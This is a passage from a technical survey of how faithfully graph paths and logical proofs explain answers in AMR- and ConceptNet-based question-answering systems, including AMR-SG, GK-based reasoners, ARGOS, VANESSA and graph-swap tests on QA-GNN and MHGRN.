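In each round, the network updates a sentence's vector by adding the vectors of the sentences linked to it. It weights each vector by 1/√(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of links the two sentences have. If the statement has four links, a fact with one link gets a weight of 1/√4, or 0.5, and a fact with four links gets 1/√16, or 0.25. The network then multiplies the sum by learned weights and sets negative values to zero. After two rounds, the statement's vector can include information from a fact that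 shares no concept with it but is linked to it through another fact. Two rounds gave the best accuracy on OpenBookQA, whose questions mostly need two facts.

These weights depend only on how many links each sentence has, so a high weight doesn't mean that a fact is relevant. The network also has no learned attention weights from which to draw a path.

A gate finally mixes the statement's vector from the graph network, x_graph, with RoBERTa's summary of the text, x_text:

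```
λ     = σ(W_λ [x_text, x_graph] + b_λ)
mixed = λ x_graph + (1 − λ) x_text
score = W_o mixed + b_o
```

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the W and b terms are learned. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, if x_text is 1, x_graph is 3 and λ is 0.2, the mixture is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, which is closer to the text value.

The facts affect the score through both x_text and the graph network, so λ does not measure how much the answer depends on them. RoBERTa reads the facts when it produces x_text, so they could decide the answer even at λ = 0. The graph network starts from RoBERTa's word vectors, so a λ of 1 would not isolate the effect of the graph. Xu and colleagues report no values of λ.

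### What the paths add to accuracy

Xu and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time and measured accuracy on the 500 test questions of OpenBookQA. They used RoBERTa and AristoRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa first trained on RACE, a large set of exam questions about short texts.

| Input | RoBERTa (%) | AristoRoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 64.8 | 70.0 |
| 15 facts from the search engine | 68.8 | 78.4 |
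| 15 facts chosen by paths | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| The same facts, with the graph network | 74.2 | 81.6 |

On the test questions, choosing the facts by paths gave 21 more correct answers with RoBERTa and 15 more with AristoRoBERTa. On the 500 development questions, the gains were 25 and 6. Since all four results improved, the selection probably helps. Adding the graph network made little difference. With RoBERTa, it gained six correct answers on the test questions but lost two on the development questions, and with AristoRoBERTa it gained one on each set. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from which facts RoBERTa reads. On ARC-Challenge, the full system scored 68.94%, compared with 66.47% for AristoRoBERTa with ordinary retrieval, a difference of about 29 correct answers out of 1,172.

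The size of the gain for RoBERTa depends on the comparison. The search engine's 15 facts in the table are a mixture of 5 from the open book and 10 from the ARC Corpus. Xu and colleagues also tried other mixtures, and rated the facts for the correct answers to 50 questions by hand. They called a set of facts complete if it filled the whole gap between question and answer:

| 15 facts supplied | Complete sets, out of 50 | RoBERTa (%) | AristoRoBERTa (%) |
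|---|---|---|---|
| Search: 5 open book, 10 ARC Corpus | 23 | 68.8 | 78.4 |
| Search: 10 open book, 5 ARC Corpus | 21 | 70.4 | 77.4 |
| Search: 15 open book | 13 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
| Full AMR-SG | 28 | 74.2 | 81.6 |

RoBERTa scored 72.2% with 15 facts from the open book and no graph. Path selection without the graph network scored 73.0%, which is only four more questions correct. For AristoRoBERTa, the advantage over the best search mixture is still 15 questions.

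AMR-SG received better ratings. The share of complete sets rose from 0.46 to 0.56, and the number of informative facts per question rose from 2.50 to 2.98 out of 15. The rise in completeness amounts to five questions, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether the raters knew which method had chosen the facts.

These same completeness ratings were only loosely related to accuracy. Among the three search mixtures, RoBERTa was most accurate with the facts that people rated least complete. This is probably because each OpenBookQA question is based on one fact from the open book, and that fact apparently helped RoBERTa more than a chain that looked complete to a person. The search engine found the fact for 68.4% of questions when it retrieved only from the open book, compared with 56.4% for the mixture of 5 and 10.

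Even AMR-SG left 22 of the 50 sets incomplete. If these questions are typical, AristoRoBERTa answered about 41 of the 50 correctly, so it got at least 13 right without a complete chain of facts. For those, it must have relied on something else, such as knowledge from its training or clues in the wording.

### More accurate graphs did not help

The paths run through automatic AMR graphs, so better graphs should lead to better facts. Xu and colleagues tested this by writing error-free AMR graphs for all the facts in the open book. In one version of the system, they replaced the parser's graphs for these facts with the error-free ones and kept the automatic graphs for the other facts and the statements. In another version, they also trained the parser further on the error-free graphs and used it to parse everything else, about 900,000 sentences.

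| Graphs | Accuracy on OpenBookQA (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All automatic | 81.6 | 408 |
| Error-free for the open book, automatic elsewhere | 80.2 | 401 |
| Error-free for the open book, retrained parser elsewhere | 80.4 | 402 |

Xu and colleagues conjecture that the corrected graphs did worse because people and parsers choose different concepts for similar meanings. Suppose a person represents "conductor" as a thing that is the ARG0 of conduct-01, while the parser produces a single node, conductor. If the open-book fact uses the person's version and a fact from the ARC Corpus uses the parser's, the two graphs don't connect at that concept, and the system may miss both facts. If the parser handles both sentences, it makes the same mistake in each and the graphs still connect, so consistent graphs can be more useful for merging than correct ones.

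This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Xu and colleagues cite the improvement from 80.2% to 80.4% with the retrained parser, which should choose concepts more like those in the hand-written graphs, but that is a difference of one question. If consistency were the main problem, the retrained parser should have recovered more of the lost accuracy. Counting the connections in each version would have tested the conjecture directly, but they report no such count.

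The drop of seven questions, or 1.4 points, may also be partly chance. In a later system by the same group, accuracy on OpenBookQA varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points. Two single runs could easily differ by half a point, though a difference of 1.4 points would be less common. It is safer to conclude that correcting the open-book graphs brought no visible gain. A full test would also need error-free graphs for the other 900,000 sentences, which would take a trained annotator more than 100,000 hours at the speed Banarescu and colleagues report.

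Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found something similar in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, when they put AMR graphs into the prompts of large language models. They asked the models for the names in 131 sentences that had human-made AMR graphs. Human-made graphs raised the score by 0.03 points and parser graphs by 1.91, a difference well within chance. Their experiment didn't depend on merging graphs, so consistent concept choice can't explain this result.

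If AMR-SG works at least as well with a graph that gets some meanings wrong, then it uses the graph mainly as an index of which sentences mention the same things, and its paths should be read that way. This is consistent with the decision to ignore roles. It also suggests that better parsers would change little, and parsers have not become much better since. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), the best parser compared was SPRING, from 2021, with a Smatch score of 0.845, and two general-purpose language models scored far lower.

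### Training the search with reasoning chains

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Reasoning Chains for Multi-hop Science Question Answering* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2021), used the paths to improve the search for facts. Its system retrieves facts in two rounds and adds each fact from the first round to the query for the second, so it can find a fact about earthquakes after finding one about seismographs. It then builds a merged AMR graph, converts the connecting paths into chains of facts, and trains the retriever on these chains to recognize which facts belong together.

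The follow-up also no longer allows two graphs to merge at a concept that is the root of either, because roots are mostly verbs and may create "unwanted shortcuts". For example, many unrelated sentences have a root like have-03. The rule removes some bad connections, but it still doesn't take roles into account.

The new system scored 82.4% on OpenBookQA, with four more correct answers than AMR-SG, and 69.20% on ARC-Challenge, with three more. The effect of the chains is clearer from four repeated runs on OpenBookQA, where accuracy averaged 81.70% with training on the chains and 80.55% without it.

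Part of this training rewards the retriever when the language model answers correctly after reading a chain's facts. The reward encourages useful chains on average, but it doesn't show that the model used any particular chain. AristoRoBERTa, which also reads the facts in this system, answers 70% of the questions correctly without any facts, so some chains are rewarded for an answer the model would have given anyway.

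Both papers give a path for the question "Which requires energy to move?", with the candidates weasel, willow, mango and poison ivy:

| System | Path from the question to weasel |
|---|---|
| AMR-SG | energy → move-01 → weasel |
| Follow-up | energy → animal → predator → weasel |

The follow-up's path contains the reason a person would give: a weasel is an animal, and animals need energy to move. AMR-SG's path joins the fact about animals to a sentence about how a weasel's slender body lets it move over terrain. A sentence about willow branches moving in the wind could have produced an equally good path to willow. The question and answer are the same in both cases, but the paths differ because the systems retrieved different facts.

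### What such a path explains

An AMR-SG path faithfully explains why the system supplied certain facts. The path from seismograph to ground is enough to account for the system including the two earthquake facts, which lie on it. If the parser had used different concepts for "earthquake" in the two facts, this path would not exist. The system might still have included them through another path, though, because it searches for all connecting paths and the paper prints only one.

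The path does not show why RoBERTa ranked the ground above the weather. RoBERTa receives the selected facts as text, without the path, and can use one, all or none of them. The graph network receives only the links between whole sentences, so it cannot use a path through tool and measure-01 either. Testing whether the answer depended on the earthquake facts would require removing them and running the system again. Xu and colleagues removed the facts for all questions at once, which shows that facts help on average but not for which questions they mattered.

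The graph could also affect the answer through the number of facts it supplies, which no single path would show. The system selects facts separately for each candidate, and a wrong candidate may have fewer connecting paths and therefore fewer facts. RoBERTa could learn during training that a candidate with many facts is usually right, regardless of what those facts are. It would then choose the ground because the other candidates had less text. Neither paper tests for this, but one could do so by padding every candidate's set to 15 facts with irrelevant sentences.

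Several newer systems use graphs in a similar way to choose text for large language models:

- Dong, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget to Connect! Improving RAG with Graph-based Reranking*, link 100 retrieved documents whose AMR graphs share concepts and use a graph network to rank them. They measured the ranking by averaging 1/rank over the documents that contain an answer. On the test questions of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this raised the score from 18.0 to 25.7 out of 100.
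- Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing Long Context for Enhancing RAG with AMR-based Concept Distillation*, replace the documents with a list of important concepts from their AMR graphs and disregard the numbered roles. In *Concept than Document* (2025), Shi, Sun and colleagues discard all the edges and leave the language model to work out how the concepts are related.
- *SentGraph* (2026) follows paths through a graph whose nodes are whole sentences, without AMR, and gives the sentences on them to a large language model along with the question.

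Choosing text in this way differs from adding AMR graphs to the model's input, which brought no consistent gain in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*. A graph may well be useful for finding facts even if including it in the input doesn't help the model. But the language model still produces the answer, so a path through the graph can explain which facts the model read, but not how it used them.

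## Deriving the answer from the graph by logic

AMR-SG uses the graph to select facts, and a language model then chooses the answer. Other systems translate the graph into logical formulas and pass them to a reasoner, a program that derives new statements from given ones by fixed rules of logic. The answer is whatever the reasoner can prove from the formulas. Because the proof is part of the computation that produced the answer, it is much more plausible as the reason for that answer than a path drawn afterwards.

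### From a sentence to a proof

Verrev (2022), in *Combining Semantic Parsing Frameworks for Automated Knowledge Base Construction*, describes a pipeline of this kind for commonsense questions. It parses each sentence into both AMR and Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme for marking grammar that stays close to the actual words. It then converts the result to first-order logic, a language for statements about objects and their relations, in a format that a reasoning engine called GK can read. Verrev had not yet built the last step, answering questions. A 2023 pipeline built around GK does answer them, but it uses UD without AMR.

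The following simplified example combines AMR with GK's way of reasoning. The text is "The boy put the butter in the oven", and the question is "What will melt?" The AMR graph of the text is:

```
(p / put-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (b2 / butter)
   :ARG2 (o / oven))
```

In the translation, each concept becomes a property and each role becomes a relation:

```
put(p)
boy(b)        ARG0(p, b)
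butter(b2)    ARG1(p, b2)
oven(o)       ARG2(p, o)
```

For put-01, ARG2 is the destination, so the last line means that the butter went into the oven. In the question's graph, the ARG1 of melt-01 is amr-unknown, so the reasoner has to find an X for which it can prove melt(X).

None of these formulas mentions melting, so the reasoner also needs a commonsense rule, in which capital letters stand for any object or event:

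```
put(E) ∧ ARG1(E, X) ∧ butter(X) ∧ ARG2(E, Y) ∧ oven(Y)
   → melt(X), unless off(Y)
```

Classical logic has no such "unless". Adding a premise there never removes a conclusion, whereas a person who hears that the oven is off will stop expecting the butter to melt. GK uses default logic, in which a rule applies as long as the reasoner can't prove the exception. The proof goes as follows:

1. The reasoner matches the rule to the text, with p for E, b2 for X and o for Y. All five conditions hold.
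2. It provisionally concludes melt(b2).
3. It tries to prove off(o) and fails.
4. It accepts melt(b2). Since b2 is butter, the answer is "the butter".

If the text continues with "The oven is off", the attempt in step 3 succeeds and the reasoner discards the answer. This works only if the system identifies the oven in both sentences as the same one. An AMR graph covers a single sentence, so Verrev's program keeps a record of the people and things mentioned so far, which also lets it connect "he" to an earlier "John".

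### What the proof explains

This proof is faithful to the reasoner by construction. The reasoner used every fact in it to derive the answer, and the proof would fail without the fact that the butter went into the oven. The proof also depends on the roles. If ARG1 and ARG2 were swapped, the graph would mean that the oven was inside the butter, and the rule would not apply, whereas AMR-SG would find the same connections either way.

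Even so, the printed proof omits part of the computation, because GK does not print its failed attempts to prove the exception. The answer depends on those failures, and GK searches for only a limited time. If a longer search would have proved that the oven was off, the user would see the same explanation as if there were no exception.

The proof also starts from the formulas, so it can't explain where they came from. If the parser lost the negation in "The boy did not put the butter in the oven", the reasoner would produce the same proof, and every step would be valid. The parser is a neural network, so explaining why it produced this graph is as hard as explaining why a text encoder preferred one candidate. The proof also doesn't show whether a person wrote the butter rule or a program extracted it from ConceptNet.

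*NL2LOGIC* (2026), which presents a method for translating text into logic with a language model, warns that translation errors can make the premises contradict each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so a proof that relies on the contradiction is worthless. If the formulas implied that the oven was both off and not off, a classical reasoner could prove that the boy will melt. GK limits this danger by accepting only proofs that use a formula from the question.

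### Too few rules, and too many

Verrev tested the parsers on 58 sentences and graded the output personally, without reference graphs. The AMR parser scored 0.94 out of 1. That is good for a single sentence, but a proof often needs several. If the parser got 94% of sentences right, a proof based on three of them would start from correct formulas only 83% of the time.

The translation into logic also adds errors. Verrev's program interprets the numbered roles differently depending on whether a sentence is a general statement, a fact about a named thing, or a description of a situation. It recognised general statements and situations well, with scores of 0.91 and 0.95 on F1, the same combination of precision and recall that Smatch uses. It scored 0.18 for facts about named things because it mostly mistook them for situations. It also drops the sense numbers of frames, so decline-01 (to fall)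 and decline-02 (to refuse) both become "decline".

The supply of rules is a bigger obstacle. Verrev notes that ConceptNet and similar sources lack most everyday knowledge and contain many English phrases that no program has yet turned into logic. The 2023 pipeline combined eight such sources into 18.5 million rules, but more than 15 million of them only infer something from the class a thing belongs to, such as that a bird can fly. Those do not include rules about events, such as what happens to butter in an oven. The full set is also so large that GK may not find a proof in reasonable time when the answer depends on it. The pipeline scored about 95% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcuts of machine-learning systems, but did very badly on most standard benchmarks.

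The system in *Leveraging Abstract Meaning Representation for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Kapanipathi, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2020) largely avoids the shortage of rules because it answers factual questions, not commonsense ones. The facts are already in DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. For "Which actors starred in Spanish movies produced by Benicio del Toro?", the system finds the shortest paths in the AMR graph from amr-unknown to the two named entities, Spain and Benicio del Toro, then replaces the frames on these paths with DBpedia relations, star-01 with "starring" and produce-01 with "producer". The result is a logical query, and DBpedia's facts determine the answer. A user can read the query to see what the system looked for.

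The system's F-score was 31.26 out of 100 on QALD-9, which has 150 test questions, and 44.45 on the larger LC-QuAD 1.0. The best earlier systems in the comparison scored 29.81 and 33.00. Matching frames to DBpedia relations was a weak point, with an F1 score of 0.55 on LC-QuAD development questions, compared with 0.86 for finding the named entities. The shape of the AMR graph can also cause failures. The graph for "What cities are located on the sides of mediterranean sea?" has a separate node for "side", so the query includes a condition that nothing in DBpedia satisfies.

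Kapanipathi and colleagues report that a 1.4% improvement in the parser's Smatch score raised this system's overall performance by 1.2%, whereas corrected graphs brought AMR-SG no visible gain. The difference makes sense, because a query must have the right relation between the right things, while AMR-SG only requires two sentences to share a concept.

Social rules are closer to common sense. Chanin and Hunter (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning*, translate rules of thumb such as "It's rude to hang up on someone" from English through AMR into logic:

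```
hang-up(H) ∧ ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H)
```

The situation "Hanging up on my cousin" gives the facts hanging(h), ARG2(h, p) and person(p). An ordinary reasoner could not apply the rule, because "hanging" is not "hang-up" and "person" is not "someone". Chanin and Hunter's reasoner instead compares the words' vectors and accepts a match if the vectors are similar enough.

The graphs of the rule and the situation must still have similar shapes to match, and often they don't. The system therefore also tries versions of each graph with a whole branch merged into one node, which gets an averaged vector. In a test on 10,000 pairs of rules and situations, it missed most of the true matches when the graphs allowed little merging, and found many more when they allowed a lot. But a merged branch no longer has roles or separate concepts, so the proof then includes a step based only on two phrases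 having similar vectors, with no explanation of why they do.

### Rules written by a language model

A language model contains much everyday knowledge, so it can supply missing rules that a question needs. It can also do the parsing. In *Experiments with LLMs for Converting Language to Logic*, Tammet, Järv and colleagues (2024) tried language models both for the whole translation from language to logic and for separate stages of the GK pipeline.

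*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGOS, a system that alternates between a logic solver and a language model and does not use AMR. In one example, ARGOS receives a children's text about the arctic fox, whose coat turns white in winter, and must decide whether the coat turns white "because white absorbs the sun and is warmer". The solver can't prove this true or false from the text. ARGOS therefore prompts the language model to complete a rule that begins with something already proved, and gets "if the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun". The same model then rates whether the rule is common sense and whether it is relevant. If both ratings are high enough, the solver runs again. Here, two more rules lead to the conclusion that white does not absorb the sun, so the statement is false.

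Cotnareanu and colleagues compared ARGOS with other methods on true-or-false questions. These are the results with the smaller of two Llama 3 models, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026:

| Method | FOLIO (%) | CLUTRR (%) | CosmosQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic solver without added rules | 43 | 50 | 35 |
| Language model, majority of 20 answers | 71 | 69 | 81 |
| ARGOS, solver only | 59 | 72 | not reported |
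| ARGOS | 81 | 76 | 83 |

FOLIO consists of logic problems written by people, and CLUTRR asks about family relationships. The versions used here leave out some of the background information. CosmosQA, which asks commonsense questions about short texts, is the closest of the three to CommonsenseQA. On CosmosQA, ARGOS scored two points higher than the language model, but with the larger Llama model both scored 90%. With the smaller model, the largest gain was on QUAIL, which also asks questions about texts rather than posing formal logic problems. Accuracy there rose from 68% to 82%.

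The full ARGOS system also does not always derive its answer by logic. When the solver fails, the system asks the language model for five answers and accepts the majority answer if enough of them agree. Without this fallback, accuracy on FOLIO falls from 81% to 59%, so many of the correct answers probably have no proof.

Cotnareanu and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind correct answers by hand. They call it "faithful" in 85% of cases for ARGOS and 72% for the language model's own written reasoning, but they were checking whether the reasoning was correct. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, a proof that uses a false rule is still faithful if the solver actually used that rule. Proofs could well contain false rules, because in a review of 50 proposed rules, the language model correctly judged whether a rule was common sense only 76% of the time.

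Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, keep AMR as the step between language and logic. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part, such as "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella." Given the premise and the claim, the language model DeepSeek v3.2 writes one to three short statements that connect them. An AMR parser and a translator turn the premise, the claim and the connecting statements into formulas, and a solver checks whether the claim follows.

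The model receives the claim before it writes the connecting statements and is instructed to end at that claim. A successful proof therefore shows that some chain of statements leads to the claim, but not that the statements are true. The same prompt also requires a second chain that leads to a neutral or contradictory conclusion.

Matching formulas by similarity can also lead to bad inferences. Feng and Hunter treat two formulas as the same if their vectors are similar enough. "Tiger walk" and "tiger move" have a similarity of 0.85, above a threshold of 0.6, so the system can correctly infer that a walking tiger is moving. But similarity works in both directions, so the system could also infer that a moving tiger is walking.

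Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, link phrases using a language-inference model that judges whether one entails or contradicts the other, so a link may hold in one direction but not the other. Their system chooses between two candidates and was tested on five tasks, including αNLI, where it picks the better explanation of a situation. When several links are possible, it scores each candidate under many combinations of links and averages the results. This raised accuracy by 3 to 31 percentage points compared with using only the most confident links. Much of that gain came from breaking ties, since it shrinks to between 0.5 and 6 points if a tie counts as half right. The system records the formulas, links and scores, so a user can retrace its choice. But the choice rests on an average over many combinations, so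 the record is harder to read than a single proof.

### Locating the error

Sadeddine and Suchanek (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*, object to systems in which a language model writes the formulas. They argue that someone who doesn't trust the model to reason has no reason to trust its translation into logic. Their system, VANESSA, splits sentences into logical parts with simple rules and uses a language model only to judge whether one phrase entails another. For example, the model judges whether someone who "hates even the idea of cheese" does not like cheese. These judgements appear in the proof in a different colour from the logical steps, so that a person can check them one by one.

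VANESSA's results depend heavily on these judgements. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, a version that only matched identical phrases had a precision of 97% but a recall of 24%. A version that used the language model Ministral 3 instead had a precision of 93% and a recall of 98%. On FOLIO, however, VANESSA with Ministral 3 answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Ministral 3 on its own answered 64%. VANESSA also needs the text to contain all the relevant information, so it can't answer commonsense questions like those in CommonsenseQA.

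The argument for such systems is that a person can find and correct their errors. Chanin and Hunter make this argument for social rules, saying that a user could delete a rule that expresses a prejudice. If the butter example gave a wrong answer, a user could check whether the graph misrepresented the sentence, whether the rule was false, or whether it lacked an exception such as a power cut. Correcting the rule would also correct every later answer that depends on it, whereas a path drawn from attention weights contains no comparable rule to edit.

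This advantage is greatest when the reasoner has found a wrong proof. When it finds no proof, there is no faulty step to inspect, and the cause could be any missing rule. On FOLIO, the version of VANESSA without a language model was never wrong when it answered yes or no, but it found only 3% of the yes-or-no answers.

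## Giving the model another question's graph

Unlike a logical reasoner, which can't answer without its formulas, a system that also has a text encoder may do well without its graph. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* (Aglionby and Teufel, 2022) tested this by training two systems on graphs that belonged to other questions. Both scored about as well as with the right graphs. The graphs came from ConceptNet and contained no AMR, but the systems are similar in design to the one by Lim and colleagues.

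### Three systems with the same basic design

For each candidate answer, KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN look up the concepts in the question and the candidate in ConceptNet and extract a subgraph that connects them. A small neural network then scores the candidate from the text embedding and the graph embedding. Because each candidate has its own graph, the graphs can affect which candidate scores highest. In the published design of Lim and colleagues, by contrast, all candidates appear to share one graph.

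In *KagNet*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) collect paths of up to three edges between question concepts and candidate concepts. Attention weights determine how much each path contributes to the vector for its pair of concepts, and how much each pair contributes to the graph embedding. To explain an answer, they pick the pairs with the highest weights and then the top one or two paths for each pair. They call the system "transparent and interpretable" because of these weights.

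MHGRN, short for multi-hop graph relation network, comes from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*. It also works with whole paths, and its explanation is the path with the highest weight. For a question about where a child sits at a desk, they give this path as evidence for the answer, schoolroom:

```
child → AtLocation → classroom → Synonym → schoolroom
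```

*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses a network in which neighbouring concepts exchange messages over five rounds. The paper explains an answer by following the highest attention weights through the graph. In one example, these lead from "elevator" and "basement" to "building", then to the answer, "office building".

The graphs seemed to improve accuracy. On 1,241 CommonsenseQA questions, Yasunaga and colleagues report 68.7% for the language model RoBERTa-large alone, 71.1% with MHGRN and 73.4% with QA-GNN. KagNet raised BERT-large's accuracy from 55.8% to 57.2% on the same questions, but raised RoBERTa's only from 77.47% to 77.56% on the official development questions.

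### Where the text enters the graph encoder

None of the three graph encoders works from the graph alone. In MHGRN, the text embedding s helps to set the weight of each path:

```
weight(path) ∝ β(relations, s) × γ(type of first concept, type of last concept, s)
```

The factor β scores the sequence of relations, and γ scores the types of the two end concepts. A concept's type indicates only whether it occurs in the question, the candidate or neither. The text embedding also affects how much weight paths of different lengths receive and how the encoder pools the candidate's concepts.

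This formula doesn't include the concepts themselves. If desk is connected to schoolroom by the same two relations as child, the two paths get the same weight, and the choice to display the one from child is arbitrary. Classroom, the concept in the middle of the path, makes the path convincing to a reader but matters even less in the model. The message from child to schoolroom depends on the vector for child and on the two relations, but not on the vector for classroom. In the single-layer version that Aglionby and Teufel tested, any other concept connected by the same relations could replace classroom without changing this message.

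QA-GNN adds the text embedding to the graph as a node, called the context node, and links it to every concept that occurs in the question or the candidate. The context node exchanges messages with these concepts, so after the first round their vectors contain information from the text. After five rounds, a high weight on the edge between elevator and building may reflect the text as much as what ConceptNet contains about elevators.

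The context node brings information from the question's text into the graph. This matters for negation. One question asks what a round brush would be an example of if people didn't use it for hair, and its ConceptNet subgraph includes hair but can't represent the negation. On questions with negation, QA-GNN scored 58.8%, compared with 54.2% for RoBERTa alone. When Yasunaga and colleagues removed the edges between the context node and the concepts, the score fell to 55.1%, so most of the gain depended on those edges.

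KagNet uses the text in both ways. Aglionby and Teufel group it with MHGRN as a model that uses the text embedding to weight facts, but KagNet's equations also attach a vector computed from the text to the vector for each pair of concepts. The final scorer would receive that text vector even if the paths were useless.

A later system, *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022), mixes text and graph further by adding a special token to the text and a special node to the graph. After each of the upper layers, a small network combines the vectors of the token and the node and returns an updated vector to each. GreaseLM scored 0.9 points higher on CommonsenseQA than the best earlier combination of language model and graph. Aglionby and Teufel consider the additional mixing a step backwards for explanation, because it makes it harder to attribute anything in the graph encoder to the graph.

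### The argument from incompleteness

Aglionby and Teufel argue that no path taken from such a graph encoder can be highly faithful to the whole system. The scorer uses both the text and graph embeddings, but the explanation comes only from the graph encoder. The text encoder is a pretrained language model that can answer many of the questions by itself, so it very likely contributes facts that are missing from the explanation.

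The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much the explanation omits. An explanation that omits a tenth of the reasons could still be useful, especially if it is labelled as covering only the graph's contribution, but a path that omits nearly all of them explains very little. Aglionby and Teufel also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they needed a way to estimate how much the graph encoder contributes to the model's answers.

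### The swap test

They assume that the graph encoder can provide a faithful explanation only if large changes to its input have a large effect on the model's behaviour. They made such a change by shuffling the subgraphs among the questions, so a model might receive the question about the child at a desk with a graph about elevators and basements. If the model relies mainly on the graph encoder, accuracy should fall to chance.

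They tested MHGRN and QA-GNN with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder, in three versions. One was the original system. Another removed the text embedding from the final scorer. In the third, they also froze the text encoder, so that training could not adapt it to the questions. Without such training, RoBERTa's embeddings gave accuracy only just above chance. These are the average test accuracies over ten runs with different random seeds:

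| Model | CommonsenseQA, right graphs (%) | CommonsenseQA, swapped graphs (%) | OpenBookQA, right graphs (%) | OpenBookQA, swapped graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, original | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| MHGRN, original | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| QA-GNN, no text embedding in scorer | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| MHGRN, no text embedding in scorer | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
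| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

Chance is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on OpenBookQA, though Aglionby and Teufel give 25% for both.

For the original systems, swapping the graphs made no significant difference on either dataset. QA-GNN lost 0.54 points on CommonsenseQA, or about seven of the 1,241 questions, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.02 points between its runs with the right graphs. On OpenBookQA, it did slightly better with the wrong graphs. Both models scored higher with the right graphs on CommonsenseQA, so a benefit of about half a point may be real. But it would be tiny for models that score about 50 points above chance with either kind of graph.

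QA-GNN's advantage over RoBERTa alone was also much smaller than first reported. Yasunaga and colleagues had reported 73.41%, 4.7 points above RoBERTa. Aglionby and Teufel's ten runs with the right graphs averaged 70.26%, only 1.6 points above the same RoBERTa figure. They did not run RoBERTa alone under their own conditions, so this comparison is approximate.

The results without the text embedding in the scorer are more surprising. For QA-GNN, the code removes the text embedding and the final vector of the context node, so the scorer receives only a vector pooled from the graph. Even when that graph belongs to another question, QA-GNN answers 60.68% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. The information must come from the text, which can still reach the other nodes through the context node. One could still follow the highest attention weights through such a graph, but the path might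 be unrelated to the question, such as one from "basement" to "building" for a question about crabs.

MHGRN has no such node, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA falls to chance when it is given another question's graph. Aglionby and Teufel argue that any reasoning it does can appear in a graph explanation, because the text only weights the paths. But the weights can also transmit a decision that the text encoder has already made. Suppose two paths reach schoolroom, with messages of 1 and −1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.8, and reversing the weights gives −0.8. If the text encoder already favours schoolroom, it can choose weights that make the sum positive, whatever the two paths are about.

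Something like this may have happened on OpenBookQA. With swapped graphs and no text embedding in the scorer, MHGRN averaged 31.96%, with a standard deviation of 13.18 points. Two runs at about 57% and eight at about 26% would produce these figures. Aglionby and Teufel do not report results for individual runs, but the wide spread suggests that in some runs the model learned to use the text despite the irrelevant graphs.

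With the text encoder frozen as well, QA-GNN falls to about chance on both datasets when the graphs are wrong. MHGRN still scores 36.00% on OpenBookQA, which is not significantly below its 41.04% with the right graphs. Aglionby and Teufel find it odd that freezing the text encoder raised this score from 31.96%, and suggest that freezing removed the influence of noise in training. The scores vary so much between runs that this four-point rise could also be due to chance.

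### When the graphs were swapped

The conclusion depends on whether Aglionby and Teufel swapped the graphs before or after training. They write that they retrained the model for each experiment, and their appendix reports that QA-GNN took an average of 2.92 hours to train on CommonsenseQA with swapped graphs and 3.29 hours with the right ones. The instructions published with their code also confirm the retraining, since the steps are to generate datasets with swapped graphs and then train and evaluate the models on them.

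The 69.72% therefore comes from models trained on wrong graphs. Training would teach such a model to ignore the graph, because nothing in it helps to predict the answer. The result shows that a model can reach about the same accuracy without the right graphs, but not that a model trained on the right graphs ignores them. That model might use the path from child to schoolroom, while a model trained on swapped graphs learns to get the same answer from the wording of the question.

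Researchers have discussed the same problem in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on only the second sentence do surprisingly well, which led some to conclude that models trained on both sentences also ignore the first. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa. The model was right 70% of the time on a standard dataset when given only the second sentence, and 91% when given both. They then edited the context in 600 examples so that the right judgement changed. Models trained on the full input judged about three quarters of the edited examples correctly, which they could not have done by ignoring the context.

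In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) object that a model trained on part of the input "is a different model". They instead train a model on the full input, then replace one part with the same part of another example and count how often the prediction changes. They found that how much models relied on only part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, which nobody could have known from retrained models.

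For graph-based systems, the two ways of swapping would support different conclusions:

| Graphs swapped | If accuracy stays the same | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The right graphs are dispensable, but a model trained on them may still use them | A model trained on the right graphs uses them |
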